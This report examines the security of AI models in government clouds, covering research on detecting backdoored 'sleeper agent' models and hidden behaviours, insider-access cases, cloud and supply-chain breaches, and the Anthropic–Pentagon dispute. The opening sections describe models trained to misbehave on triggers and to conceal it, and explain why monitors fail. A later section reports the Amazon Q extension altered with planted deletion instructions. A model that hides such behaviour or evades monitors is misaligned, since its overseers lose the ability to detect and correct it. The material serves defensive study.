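*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an influential 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behaved normally until a cue in the prompt, such as the year 2024, triggered a harmful behaviour. A linear probe, a simple classifier, separated prompts containing the trigger from the others with a score above 0.99 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. In TrojAI, probes built with knowledge of the trigger averaged 0.935. Their scores were close to perfect when the bad response came immediately after the trigger,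 and averaged 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores above 0.94 on a simple trigger, but a more complex trigger was harder to detect for several of the methods it compared.

Monitors with scores like these can still raise many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of normal prompts and the trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, staff would have to review about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Monitors can also be designed to detect the wrong sign. In Gaperon-8B, probes that identify a text's language still classified the triggered prompt as English deep into the model's processing, although the answer was going to be in French. On a cloud, the monitor would run on machines that the privileged operator maintains, so an operator able to swap the model might also be able to switch off the monitor.

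### Questioning the model

Some hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country or opposition to AI regulation, and was further trained not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

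The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that examine the model's internal activity were less effective than that tool, even though they require much more access.

Detection depended largely on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. When a model had learned it from documents describing that behaviour, the best tool found it in more than 80% of cases. When a model had learned it from example conversations and had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the tool was hardly better than chat. A real saboteur would presumably prefer the method that is harder to detect. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might find more.

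### From test models to frontier models

Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but these models are almost certainly larger than any in the experiments above, and they go through much more training after pre-training. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and some fine-tuned backdoors worked very well at 70 billion. Size alone therefore seems unlikely to protect a frontier model. Extensive later training and careful data filtering might, but no public experiment has tested this at full scale.

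The detection results are harder to extend to larger models and more realistic backdoors. Analysis of the weights became less effective as models grew, and Microsoft's scanner has no published results for models above 14 billion parameters. Many of the test backdoors were also easier to detect because they had short triggers and fixed responses. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's understanding of its situation. For example, if a model misbehaved only when it recognised a real military operation, there would be no specific trigger word or phrase to search for.

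Unlike the researchers, a real attacker would also need the behaviour to survive the developer's remaining training, escape staff notice and still work months later. So the published detection rates probably overstate how often a capable attacker's changes would be detected, but they don't show that such an attacker would succeed.

Access may matter as much as size. A developer can compare a suspect model with earlier checkpoints and go back to the training data, but a government customer may have neither. Testers who can only send prompts to a model can't use Microsoft's scanner or any other method here that reads the weights or internal activity. No public document shows whether the Pentagon's agreements allow its testers to inspect the weights of the models in its classified regions.

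## Reported cases of staff and contractors with privileged access

Employers give insiders the kind of access that researchers give themselves when they test an attack. The fullest public account of this risk in a government cloud concerns Microsoft. For nearly a decade, its engineers in China helped maintain Defense Department systems by sending commands to Americans with security clearances, who typed them in. Nobody has shown publicly that any of these engineers did harm, but prosecutors have brought charges over misuse at Opexus, a contractor that hosts federal records, and at Google.

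### How digital escorting worked

Many of the engineers who understand Microsoft's cloud are based in India, China, the European Union and elsewhere, and don't meet the Defense Department's citizenship and residence rules for administrators. ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had been pairing such engineers with "digital escorts", workers in the United States who held the necessary clearances.

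When a system needed a repair or an update, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the work. An escort picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall or installing a bug fix, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the federal cloud. One staffing company, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges each month, according to one of them.

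Few of the escorts could tell what the commands would do. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. In January 2025 Insight Global advertised for an escort at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and the advertisement listed some technical skills as "nice to have". Many escorts had recently left the military and already had clearances. Insight Global said it checked applicants' technical abilities and trained the people it hired.

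Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not recognise a malicious script with a harmless name, though he thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems. He said the escorts' main job was to make sure that engineers did not see passwords, customer data or personal information. A person with modest skills can do that, because it is fairly obvious when somebody opens a customer's file. Judging whether a command subtly weakens a system takes about as much knowledge as writing the command. Escorting therefore protected the confidentiality of the data much better than the integrity of the software, and an escort asked to install a doctored AI model would have had the same difficulty detecting the tampering.

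Microsoft told ProPublica that it also had a US employee review requests through an internal process called Lockbox, and used automated checks to look for vulnerabilities in code. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, also cited audit logs and called the remaining risk "minimal". The escort ProPublica interviewed was sure that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but didn't know whether that would happen before it did damage. Microsoft would not explain how Lockbox worked, so outsiders can't tell how much it made up for the escorts' lack of expertise.

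### Why Microsoft used escorts

Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with federal officials in the 2010s, told ProPublica that the Defense Department had asked who would be "behind the curtain" and suggested hiring US citizens to maintain its cloud. Crowley considered this too expensive and settled on escorts as "the path of least resistance". He also argued to officials at FedRAMP, the civilian accreditation scheme, that the government already bought software without knowing the nationality of everyone who wrote it.

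That argument has some merit, since a classified cloud also runs code written by people the government never vetted. But commercial code is normally tested before release, and many customers use the same version. A command typed into a live government system may get neither kind of scrutiny.

The government had long let maintenance staff visit restricted offices with escorts. Federal guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology required those escorts to have clearances and be "technically qualified". Microsoft's online escorts often had clearances but lacked the technical qualifications. A former employee involved in Microsoft's cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica that they had opposed using online escorts because it was too risky, and that Crowley and a senior executive had dismissed the concern. Crowley did not recall the discussion.

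Later warnings also had little effect. The Insight Global escort repeatedly told Microsoft about the skills gap over several years. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three other people, then closed the case and referred the information to the agency's management.

### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

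Microsoft says it disclosed the escort system to the government and that the government approved it. The 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA on 28 February 2025, which ProPublica obtained, has a few paragraphs on "Escorted Access" about two-thirds of the way through. In them, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator escorts any unscreened person who asks for access to Azure Government, its cloud for public agencies.

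Microsoft did not say in the plan that the unscreened people included foreign citizens working abroad or that the escorts might work for a staffing company, and it never mentioned China. An official could easily have read the passage as covering, for example, a newly hired American whose background check was unfinished. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had used similar wording in earlier years.

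Microsoft disclosed that it used escorts, but the plan, which DISA accepted, gave officials little chance of understanding the risk. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer under President Biden, said he had not known about the practice. He called it a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor", but also said Microsoft needed to admit it had been wrong. DISA already told reviewers to check a provider's security clearance policy when they relied on another agency's approval, but such a policy would not necessarily show who composed the commands. When ProPublica asked about escorts that summer, a DISA spokesman contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found nobody who knew of them, although the inspector general had referred Schiller's complaint to management a year earlier.

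What counts as access is also disputed. The Pentagon's rules barred foreign persons from having access to the data in question. Microsoft and DISA maintained that the engineers had no direct access because they only advised the authorised person at the keyboard. That is accurate about whose account ran the commands, but it is a poor description of who controlled the system when the authorised person couldn't evaluate the advice.

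### The data involved, and the search for misuse

The escorts worked on unclassified systems at IL4 and IL5, where the data includes material that directly supports military operations. DISA said the department used escorts only in "select unclassified environments". There is no public evidence that engineers in China worked on Microsoft's Secret cloud at IL6.

ProPublica found no case of an escorted engineer attacking a government system. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, wondered whether the escort arrangement might explain some past Chinese intrusions, but offered no evidence. The best-known of those intrusions was the 2023 theft of about 60,000 State Department emails. The federal board that investigated it blamed other security lapses at Microsoft and did not mention escorts in its report. Coker and Sherman both sat on that board and did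 not remember it discussing escorts.

In August 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent Microsoft a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and opened an investigation into the engineers in China. He wanted to know whether "they put anything in the code that we didn't know about," ProPublica reported. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, described his announcement as the initial findings of a two-week review. The Pentagon has not published the results of the later investigation. In ProPublica's July podcast, *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat* (2026), the reporters said the department would not comment on whether it had found anything.

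The case therefore shows that many unvetted people had an opportunity to do harm over many years, but not how many of them, if any, took it. Chinese law gives officials broad power to demand data, and experts told ProPublica that an engineer could hardly refuse, so the risk would have been serious even if every engineer was honest.

### The ban and the new rules

On the Friday after ProPublica's story appeared, Microsoft announced that it had stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds. Hegseth wrote the same day that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain or access the department's systems. But the following month, his department told ProPublica that escorted foreigners might be an acceptable risk for "infrastructure support", depending on their country, if they had view-only access.

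The rules that DISA issued in September 2025 followed this narrower line. According to ProPublica, they:

- limit work on the department's clouds to people from "non-adversarial countries";
- require escorts to be technically qualified in the system or code they are giving access to;
- require logs that identify the escort and the escorted person, with the country of origin, and record the commands and changes to settings.

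Congress put the ban into the annual defence policy law, which President Trump signed in December 2025. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025) reports that it covers direct and indirect access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because it covers indirect access, the ban also applies to engineers who only dictate commands. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes the ban as applying to people physically located in the listed countries, so it would not stop a foreign service from recruiting an engineer elsewhere. The law also required Hegseth to brief Congress by 1 June 2026, and requires annual briefings for three years after that, including on security incidents.

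DISA tightened its guide again on 30 June 2026. The compliance company InfusionPoints, in *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), quotes a new line that counts all of a provider's staff with access to the systems as administrators. InfusionPoints reads the guide as requiring a Tier 3 background investigation for everyone with such access at IL4, IL5 and IL6. On this reading, escorts remain acceptable for visitors without electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery workers, but can't replace vetting for anyone who provides technical support. That would end digital escorting at these levels. InfusionPoints, which sells help with these assessments, also expects providers to use remediation plans and interim controls for staff who don't yet qualify, so the change may take time to reach every support team.

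### The same practice in other federal clouds

Microsoft also used foreign engineers, including some in China, to maintain its Government Community Cloud, again with escorts. ProPublica found that parts of the Justice, Treasury, Commerce and Education departments and of the Environmental Protection Agency used this cloud. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it for criminal and civil investigations. FedRAMP had approved it for "moderate" impact data, whose loss could seriously harm an agency or individuals. Microsoft said in July 2025 that it was taking steps similar to those for the Defense Department, but didn't specify them.

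Google told ProPublica that it had no escort programme and that staff who met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements supported its sensitive systems. AWS and Oracle said they used no support from China for federal customers, but their statements do not rule out escorted engineers in other countries.

### Deleted databases at Opexus

Opexus supplies federal agencies with software for managing records and hosts much of their data. On 18 February 2025 it dismissed two engineers, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. Federal prosecutors allege that Muneeb began deleting databases of government information within minutes, and deleted about 96 in all. Many contained records of Freedom of Information Act requests, and some contained investigative files.

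According to the indictment, the company had cut off Sohaib's access by then but not Muneeb's. Prosecutors say that about a minute after deleting a Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. They also accuse the brothers of misusing their access before the dismissal. Earlier that month, they say, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint with a federal agency, and Muneeb used it to get into that person's email.

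The Justice Department announced the brothers' arrest in December 2025. The charges against both included conspiracy to commit computer fraud, and Muneeb also faced charges of computer fraud and theft of government records. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to earlier offences that included unauthorised access to State Department systems, so a background check could have found their convictions.

### Google's AI designs

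Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had legitimate access to confidential designs for the data centres where the company trains and runs its AI models. Prosecutors said that from May 2022 he copied more than a thousand files to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies in China, including one he founded. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. A rival could use the files to build the machines that produce model weights, although the files did not include any weights.

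In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 years for each theft count.

Google discovered Ding's main theft more than a year and a half after the copying began. According to prosecutors, the company noticed a smaller upload in December 2023 and accepted Ding's assurance that he had deleted the files. It had records of the earlier copying, but searched his past network activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Ding had also hidden a trip to China by having a colleague scan his badge at a Google building.

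### How the controls performed

The table compares four ordinary controls. The entries for Opexus rest on the prosecutors' allegations.

| Control | Microsoft's escorts | Opexus | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Covered the escorts but not the engineers who wrote the commands | Did not keep out two people with convictions for computer crime | Did not reveal Ding's work for Chinese companies |
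| Separation of duties | Two people took part, but often only one understood the work | One engineer could delete dozens of databases | One engineer could copy the files alone |
| Logging | Microsoft kept logs; no public finding from them | Helped to reconstruct events, but did not prevent the deletions | Revealed the copying once investigators searched |
| Removal of access | Microsoft withdrew the engineers in China after press reports | Too late for one of the two brothers | Came after the files had left |

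Separation of duties looks like the most useful of the four, provided that the second person can judge what the first is doing. Requiring a qualified colleague to approve any mass deletion would probably have stopped one angry employee at Opexus. Microsoft had a second person in every session but gained much less from it. RAND's recommendation that several people approve sensitive actions on AI model weights also depends on those people understanding what they are approving.

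Promptly removing access takes little effort and would have prevented most of the damage alleged at Opexus. It wouldn't stop someone like Ding, whom Google had no reason to dismiss while he was copying files. Against that kind of insider, an employer depends on limiting each person's access and having someone review the logs before suspicion arises.

Congress is pushing the Pentagon to do more such monitoring on its own systems. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act's…* explains that the December 2025 law makes the department's insider threat programme permanent. The programme must detect unauthorised access to classified and controlled unclassified information, and is due to start operating by October 2027 and be complete a year later. Lawmakers also asked for a plan to monitor user activity more closely on unclassified networks,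 the kind the escorts worked on.

### Cases that never come to light

These cases are not a representative sample of what insiders do. The public learns of misuse only if someone discovers and discloses it, and some kinds of misuse are more likely than others to be discovered or disclosed.

Employers are more likely to discover insider acts that cause obvious disruption. An agency notices when its database disappears, but copying a file leaves the original in place and is easier to miss. As a hypothetical example, if insiders carried out 10 deletions and 100 thefts, and employers discovered 90% of the deletions and 10% of the thefts, they would know of 9 deletions and 10 thefts. They might conclude that the two were about equally common, when theft was ten times as frequent. Secret changes to software or to a model's behaviour are probably at least as hard to notice as theft.

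Insider misuse may also never become public. A company may prefer to dismiss someone quietly, and prosecutors need evidence they can present in open court. Misuse in a classified region may itself be secret, as were some of the cases that experts vouched for to RAND. The absence of a public case from a Secret or Top Secret commercial cloud is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

Reported cases make controls look less effective than they are, because there is usually nothing to report when a background check turns away a spy or logging deters a thief. Cloud companies also don't publish how many people hold privileged access. Without that number, even a complete list of incidents would not show how likely any one operator is to misuse that access.

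## Reported breaches through management systems and suppliers

An outsider who takes over a cloud's management systems has much the same power as a privileged operator, without having passed a background check. Hackers have gained this power by exploiting software flaws and by stealing a key. They have also broken into well-defended organisations by tampering with products that those organisations then installed.

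### Why one control plane or key can expose many tenants

*Air Force Cloud One Breach* (Rees, 2026) lists what a control plane typically manages: accounts and permissions, network rules, updates, encryption keys and log settings. An intruder who fully controlled all of these could create an account, give it access to any tenant's data and turn off the logs that would reveal the intrusion. The hypervisor would offer little protection, because it relies on the control plane to determine who may use each machine.

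A stolen signing key lets an attacker impersonate a cloud's users without logging in. When someone signs in, the identity system checks their password and issues a token, a short digital statement of who they are, which it signs with a secret key. Each of the cloud's services then checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the key can sign a token in another person's name, and the services will accept it, even if the victim has a strong password and a second login step.

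The number of tenants at risk from a forged token depends on how many services trust the key used to forge it. In a large public cloud, a few keys may cover many customers. A classified region with its own identity system and keys would reject a token forged with a public cloud key, which is a good reason for DISA's rule that an IL6 cloud must have a separate management plane.

Encrypting stored data is only a partial defence, because the storage service decrypts files for anyone it accepts as an authorised user, including a thief with a forged token.

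### The breach of Cloud One

The US Air Force began Cloud One, its main cloud platform, in 2017. The platform combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. One application collates air defence radar data from across North America. Another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations, and others handle pay, personnel records and maintenance.

Three people told Reuters that hackers had breached the US Air Force's Cloud One platform, according to a 27 November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). Two of the three said the breach was discovered in the month or so before the report, during work to upgrade the system. One source said the hackers had exploited a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote.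 In theory, the intruders could have checked which military aircraft were operational or tracked shipments of spare parts, but Reuters could not establish whether they had.

The claim about the control plane is the most alarming part of the story and one of the least well supported. Rees points out that it comes from a single anonymous source, while three people vouched for the breach itself.

The next day the Associated Press published a calmer account, also from one anonymous person, which KSL carried as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system but critical parts not impacted*. That person called the breach a minor nuisance and said it had not affected any classified or mission-critical systems. The person also said the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat, though two White House councils were still investigating.

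The disruption Reuters described sounds worse than a "minor nuisance". The Air Force paused moving back-office applications to Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator rights. Staff could not update applications already on the platform, just as the technology industry was disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. These restrictions may have been precautions, so they don't prove that the hackers took anything, but they suggest officials were unsure how far the intrusion had spread. One of Reuters' sources said investigators had called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to assess the damage.

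Officials have said little about the breach. The Air Force told reporters that it does not comment on the security of specific systems. Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026) reports that a Defense Department official told AFP the department's systems were "safe, secure" but did not specifically deny the breach. The closest thing to official confirmation came from an American official who confirmed the intrusion to NBC News without giving details, according to Nightbridge's *Hackers Breach U.S. Air Force Cloud One Platform* (2026).

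The hackers may have gone unnoticed for more than six months. The Associated Press story at KSL dates their entry to early 2026, but the copy in ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system but critical parts not impacted* (2026) says only "earlier this year", so the delay could be shorter. In 2023 Cloud One's leaders had publicly boasted of a "100% success rate" against attempts to break in, a figure that can count only the attacks that the defenders noticed.

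It is also unclear which contractor was running the platform when the hackers got in. Reuters says Leidos took over from its rival SAIC in 2025. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) reports that a Leidos spokesperson gave the month as May, and it seems to mean May 2026. If so, the intrusion may have begun under one contractor and come to light under the other.

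Using four cloud companies gives the Air Force some protection if one of them fails, but much less if a single management layer controls the work on all four. The hackers may have breached that layer, because none of the early reports described a breach of the commercial clouds underneath. Rees treats the platform's control plane as separate from those of the cloud companies, but calls this an interpretation. No public document describes the route the hackers took.

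By 4 December the Air Force had not identified the hackers, the vulnerability or any data they had taken. Experts who spoke to DefenseScoop that day were most worried about the late discovery. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, said that it should be able to detect such intrusions "in minutes, let alone days". Chaillan is not a neutral critic, since he resigned in 2021 and has since accused the service of neglecting the continuous monitoring he required. But the intrusion was discovered during an upgrade, which supports his complaint.

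Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that risks "cascade" when the Air Force relies on several vendors, and called for all of them to meet stricter security requirements. Rajic also doubted that classified systems could be well protected if hackers had reached the unclassified data so easily, but that doesn't quite follow, because a classified region has its own management plane and no connection to the internet. Rajic argued more convincingly that unclassified personnel and logistics records are valuable to an adversary. A list of who maintains which aircraft, for example, would help a foreign intelligence service choose people to recruit.

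Rajic and Chaillan both thought the hackers probably had not needed AI. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expected AI to make such attacks more common. He recommended preparing to recover quickly, but said recovery can't begin until somebody notices the attack.

### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

Far more is public about a 2023 breach at Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, investigated it and published its findings in April 2024. A hacking group linked to China had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook.com mailboxes. The key should not have worked for organisations' accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, its email service accepted tokens signed with it for those accounts too.

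Together, the two failures could have given the hackers access to almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. The hackers were selective, reading the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The roughly 60,000 emails they took from the State Department were unclassified, but showed what American diplomats were writing to one another shortly before high-level talks with Beijing.

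Microsoft did not detect the theft of its key. The State Department noticed unusual access to its email in June 2023, about a month after the intrusion began, because it paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alert. Many other customers lacked those logs and could not have seen the same signs.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred." Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021. It used to replace consumer keys by hand but stopped after the process contributed to a major outage, and it had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. The board found that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked, such as replacing keys automatically. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving a mistaken explanation on its website for months. The company had suggested that the hackers found the key in data saved after a software crash,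 but investigators never found a crash file that contained it. How the hackers got the key remains unknown.

Microsoft has since made more of its detailed logs available at no extra charge. In September 2024 it said that its public and US government clouds now created, stored and automatically replaced their token-signing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key. It later began moving the signing services themselves onto machines with confidential computing. These measures should make a key much harder to copy and limit how long a stolen one is useful. They would help less against an intruder who controlled the signing service, because the intruder could use the hardware to sign a false token without seeing the key.

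The government was slower to do its part. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Outsiders still know much more about the 2023 theft than about Cloud One, mainly because of the board's report.

### Flaws that cross between tenants

In July 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a flaw in Entra ID, the system that manages identities for organisations using Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft services used a special kind of token to act on behalf of users, and an old interface failed to check which tenant such a token came from. An attacker with an account in one organisation could have become an administrator in almost any other without a stolen key.

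This could have been worse than the 2023 theft, because an administrator can change accounts and settings as well as read mail. Reading another tenant's directory through the old interface would not have left a record in the victim's logs. Mollema reported the flaw at once, and Microsoft closed it within days. Microsoft said it found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but customers could not verify this from their own logs.

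Mollema thought that national clouds with separate identity systems, such as the one Microsoft runs for the American government, were probably not exposed. But Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, which civilian agencies such as the Justice Department have used, relies on the commercial version of Entra ID. An agency can therefore buy a government cloud product and still share with commercial customers the identity system that matters most in an attack like this one.

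Attackers did exploit a smaller flaw the following year, in Entra Connect Health, a service that helps administrators monitor their identity systems. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data*, reports that Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July 2026, discovered it on 9 November and fixed it on 19 November. The attackers could read basic details about tenants but could not change anything.

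Those details included administrators' email addresses. *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) covers the resulting risk of phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to obtain passwords. The addresses aren't very secret in themselves, but an attacker can use them to identify whom to deceive in order to take over a whole tenant.

Microsoft fixed another flaw on the same day, in the older version of Azure API Management. Companies use this service as a gateway that controls which programs may call their systems, and some put AI models behind it. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes Azure API Management Classic Flaw as Actor Targets Customer Secrets* (2026), the flaw could give outsiders access to some management functions if a customer had not followed Microsoft's security advice. An intruder could then read the passwords and keys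 stored in the gateway.

Norway's National Security Authority said that an unknown actor had been looking for such secrets, and that the flaw affected several Norwegian businesses, including the energy company Equinor. It had seen no evidence that they were harmed. Microsoft has not disclosed how many customers were exposed. It also advised customers to replace their passwords, because any that had been stolen could still work after the flaw was fixed. Unlike Mollema's flaw, this one depended partly on how each customer had set up the service. The published accounts do not describe an attacker moving from one tenant into another.

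Services built for AI have had serious flaws too. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes a flaw in Azure AI Foundry, the platform where Microsoft's customers build and run AI applications. It scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and could have given an attacker greater privileges over a network. Nobody had observed an attack using it. The score alone doesn't establish that the flaw would have let one customer reach another's models or data.

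### SolarWinds and the trusted update

Strict control of keys and accounts doesn't help much if malicious code arrives in an official update. The best-known precedent is the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Russian intelligence officers broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a backdoor to the software. SolarWinds unknowingly signed the altered version and began sending it to customers in March 2020.

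Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The attackers used the backdoor to break further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. In some cases they then forged sign-in tokens to read email in the cloud, as the attackers with the stolen Microsoft key also did. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network.

Any customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, and the same would be true for a model altered before it was signed.

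### Compromises of AI software

A language model depends on a lot of software besides its weights. The Coalition for Secure AI's guide to AI supply chains covers the frameworks that developers use to train models, ready-made code for GPUs, the programs that serve answers, the filters that screen prompts and the databases that supply documents. Each has its own suppliers and updates.

An attacker could change the service's behaviour through these parts without touching the model. The coalition warns that someone who controlled a filter could switch off its protections for selected users, and that a compromised document database might leak information from one tenant to another. In a government system that retrieves classified documents, if a doctored search component left out one important report, the analyst would get a misleading answer even though the model's hash still matched the approved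 one.

In July 2025 an attacker altered the Amazon Q extension, an AI assistant that programmers use inside their code editors, by adding instructions to delete files and cloud resources. The attacker got in through an access token with excessive permissions in the project's build system. Amazon's release checks did not catch the change, and the company released the altered version to the public. AWS said that an error by the attacker stopped the instructions from running and that no customer resources were affected.

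LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets applications call models from many different developers, suffered a worse breach. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that searched computers for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent out what they found. The maintainers traced the likely cause to Trivy, a popular security scanner that attackers had compromised a few days earlier. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, which apparently exposed the credentials used to publish LiteLLM.

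A programmer noticed the malicious versions of LiteLLM because a bug in their code made a computer run out of memory. The public software repository that distributed LiteLLM blocked those versions within hours, but Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading AI developers, confirmed that the attack had affected it. Organisations that had set their systems to use an earlier version and did not update that day avoided the problem. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this practice, called pinning, along with checking each component's hash.

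A week later, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used library for sending web requests. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran a malicious version. That process had access to the certificate that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications, including ChatGPT. With the certificate, the attackers could have made malicious programs look like genuine OpenAI products. OpenAI concluded that they had probably not obtained it, but replaced it as a precaution.

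There is no public evidence that any of these three attacks altered a model or stole its weights. They mostly threatened the credentials around models, which could give an attacker a second route to the weights or the training system.

Accidental flaws can spread through the same network of suppliers. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that an unsafe method of passing data between servers had spread to several programs for running AI models, including vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, because programmers had copied code from one project to another. Someone able to reach an exposed server could have run code on the machine that held the model's weights and users' prompts. Oligo did not report any known attack that used the flaw. Installing models from several developers may not protect a government from a single fault that affects them all, because the models may run on the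 same serving software.

### Carrying updates into an isolated region

A classified region can't fetch updates from the internet, so staff must bring them in through a controlled transfer. Before installing an update, they can check its signature, scan the files and try the new version on a test system. But these checks mainly find known problems. The backdoor in SolarWinds' software had a valid signature and stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a short test would probably have missed it.

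Isolation would have made that backdoor far less useful. It had to contact a server on the internet to receive commands, and the LiteLLM attackers needed a connection to collect the secrets they stole. In a properly closed region, both programs would have run but couldn't have contacted the attackers. An outside attacker would also have to get onto the network before exploiting an ordinary software flaw there.

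Malicious code can do damage without an internet connection if its makers build in all the instructions it needs. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges this way at an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet. The table applies the same reasoning to software brought into a classified region.

| Effect of a bad update | What isolation does |
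|---|---|
| Sends passwords or documents to an outside server | Blocks it, unless someone has connected the network to the internet by accident |
| Waits for orders from an outside attacker | Blocks the orders, though the code stays on the system |
| Collects secrets for an accomplice inside | Does not prevent it, because the accomplice already has a way in |
| Deletes data or shuts systems down at a set time | Does not prevent it |
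| Changes a model's answers or the documents it receives | Does not prevent it |
| Contains an accidental flaw | Keeps outsiders from reaching it, but not other tenants or staff |

Isolation therefore protects secrets from a supplier's attack better than it protects the integrity of the model.

Waiting before installing an update also helps against some attacks. A region that accepted only versions at least a week old would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases, which lasted a few hours, but not the SolarWinds backdoor, which went undetected for about nine months. The wait would also delay urgent fixes by a week. Cloud One's users faced a similar problem when they could not install fixes after the breach. An agency could use a shorter wait for security fixes and a longer one for new features if its suppliers release them separately.

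## The court record on whether a model's developer can interfere after delivery

Two lawsuits that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon in 2026 produced an unusually detailed public account of what a developer can do after delivering a model. Officials had said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's executives swore that the company could not do this, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government still won one of the two cases, in which the judges pointed to Anthropic's influence over future versions of Claude.

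The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded a contract that permitted "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under both Section 3252, which covers the military's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 law must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in a federal district court in California.

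### Anthropic's sworn account

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin set out the technical facts in her August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She drew them mainly from sworn declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, which it gets through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplies the model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no further part in deploying it. According to the declarations, Anthropic then cannot log in to the model, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it.

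The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's answers. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its contractual ban on certain uses and could not directly see whether the military was complying.

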